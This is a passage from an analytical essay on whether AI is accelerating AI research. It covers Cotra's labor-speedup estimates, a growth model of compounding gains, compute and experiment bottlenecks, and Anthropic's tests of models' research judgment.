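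This argument relies on incentives because outsiders don't know how much computing power Anthropic's experiments used. One could also reply that AI still deserves the credit if the company bought the extra processors because AI had given it more experiments worth running. But the distinction matters for forecasts because, if faster progress requires more and more processors, it can't speed up much faster than the company can get them.

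Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Suppose training compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For total progress to rise from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which means methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times.

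Better methods require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor, so making that progress two to three times faster requires a four- to ninefold speedup in labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra thinks the labor speedup needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

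That is far above the Redwood essay's April guess of 1.55. Anthropic has had better models since then, but such a large jump in half a year would be remarkable. Extra computing power could explain some of the difference. In Cotra's model, if Anthropic had tripled its computing power for experiments, the required speedup in labor would have fallen from ninefold to threefold. METR's estimate of the acceleration could also be too high.

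### When gains compound

A laboratory can speed up once and then continue at the new pace, or its gains can compound, as an intelligence explosion requires. A simple growth equation separates the possibilities:

dA/dt = c × A^φ

A is the ability of the systems doing the research, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c stands for everything else, such as staff and processors. The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposing effects. More able systems do more research, but the remaining improvements get harder to find.

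If φ is below 1, ability keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage in each period. If φ is exactly 1, ability grows by the same percentage in every period, which is exponential growth. If φ is above 1, the percentage rises, and the equation predicts infinite ability in a finite time. No real system could reach that, so in this case some physical limit must eventually slow the growth.

Here are three systems that all gain 10% in their first round and differ only in φ:

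| φ | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Gain in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times the start | 3.9 times | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6 times | 6.7 times | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.4 times | 53 times | 58% |

After ten rounds, the three are still fairly close, and noisy data might not distinguish them. Ten rounds later, they are in different worlds.

Gains can also shrink much faster than this. If the first round improves ability by 10% and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, ability levels off near 1.2 times its starting level (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on). No value of φ produces this plateau, so it must come from a limit that the equation leaves out, such as the fixed set of tasks that may have stopped the hyperagents.

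METR's result bears on φ only indirectly. If each point on an index like AECI represents an equal percentage gain in ability, exponential growth produces a straight line, and a φ above 1 makes the line bend upward. Anthropic's line did bend upward, but it could have done so with a lower φ, because c isn't constant in a company that keeps hiring people and buying processors.

AI progress can speed up once for a reason that doesn't repeat. Epoch AI found that its index of the best public models began to rise by 14 points a year in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. The rate increased because people had invented reasoning models, and then it held steady. Researchers would need to see the rate rise several times in a row to distinguish compounding progress from another one-time increase.

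Cotra calculates that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important if true, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

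### Computing power, experiment time and the choice of problems

The best public evidence that laboratories are short of computing power comes from an unintended effect of new security rules at OpenAI. In August 2026, the rules restricted experiments on Astra-class models, and the number of processors assigned to those experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers assigned more processors to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

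How much limited computing power slows progress depends on whether labor can replace it. In Greenblatt's formula, more labor always helps, but by less and less. With the same processors, ten times the labor yields about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labor yields about 12.6 times. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra labor eventually adds nothing. AI can also loosen this limit by reducing the computing power that experiments need, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale.

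Experiments also take time, however fast the researchers think. Small ones finish sooner, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but they can mislead. The agents' solution to the supervision problem worked in small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones, so slower tests on large models were still necessary.

Human code review also takes time, and Anthropic reports that it became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change first. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

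The remaining limit is knowing what to work on. Agents at OpenAI do more of every kind of research work than they did in January, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what they produce, and people set the priorities. Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models only what came before each moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

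Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The choice of moments favored the models because the researcher had made a mistake in each one. On 127 other moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So models are getting better at noticing a bad direction, but they rarely improve on a good one. Both tests also concern the next step in a session, a much smaller decision than what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

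Anthropic argues that research could speed up enormously even if models never learn to choose problems well, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models could do that work while people spend all their time setting directions, which is a small part of research. The same argument implies that if setting directions takes 5% of the work and only people can do it, research can become at most 20 times as fast, however good the models are at the other 95%. For research to keep speeding up beyond that, models would have to get good at choosing problems too.
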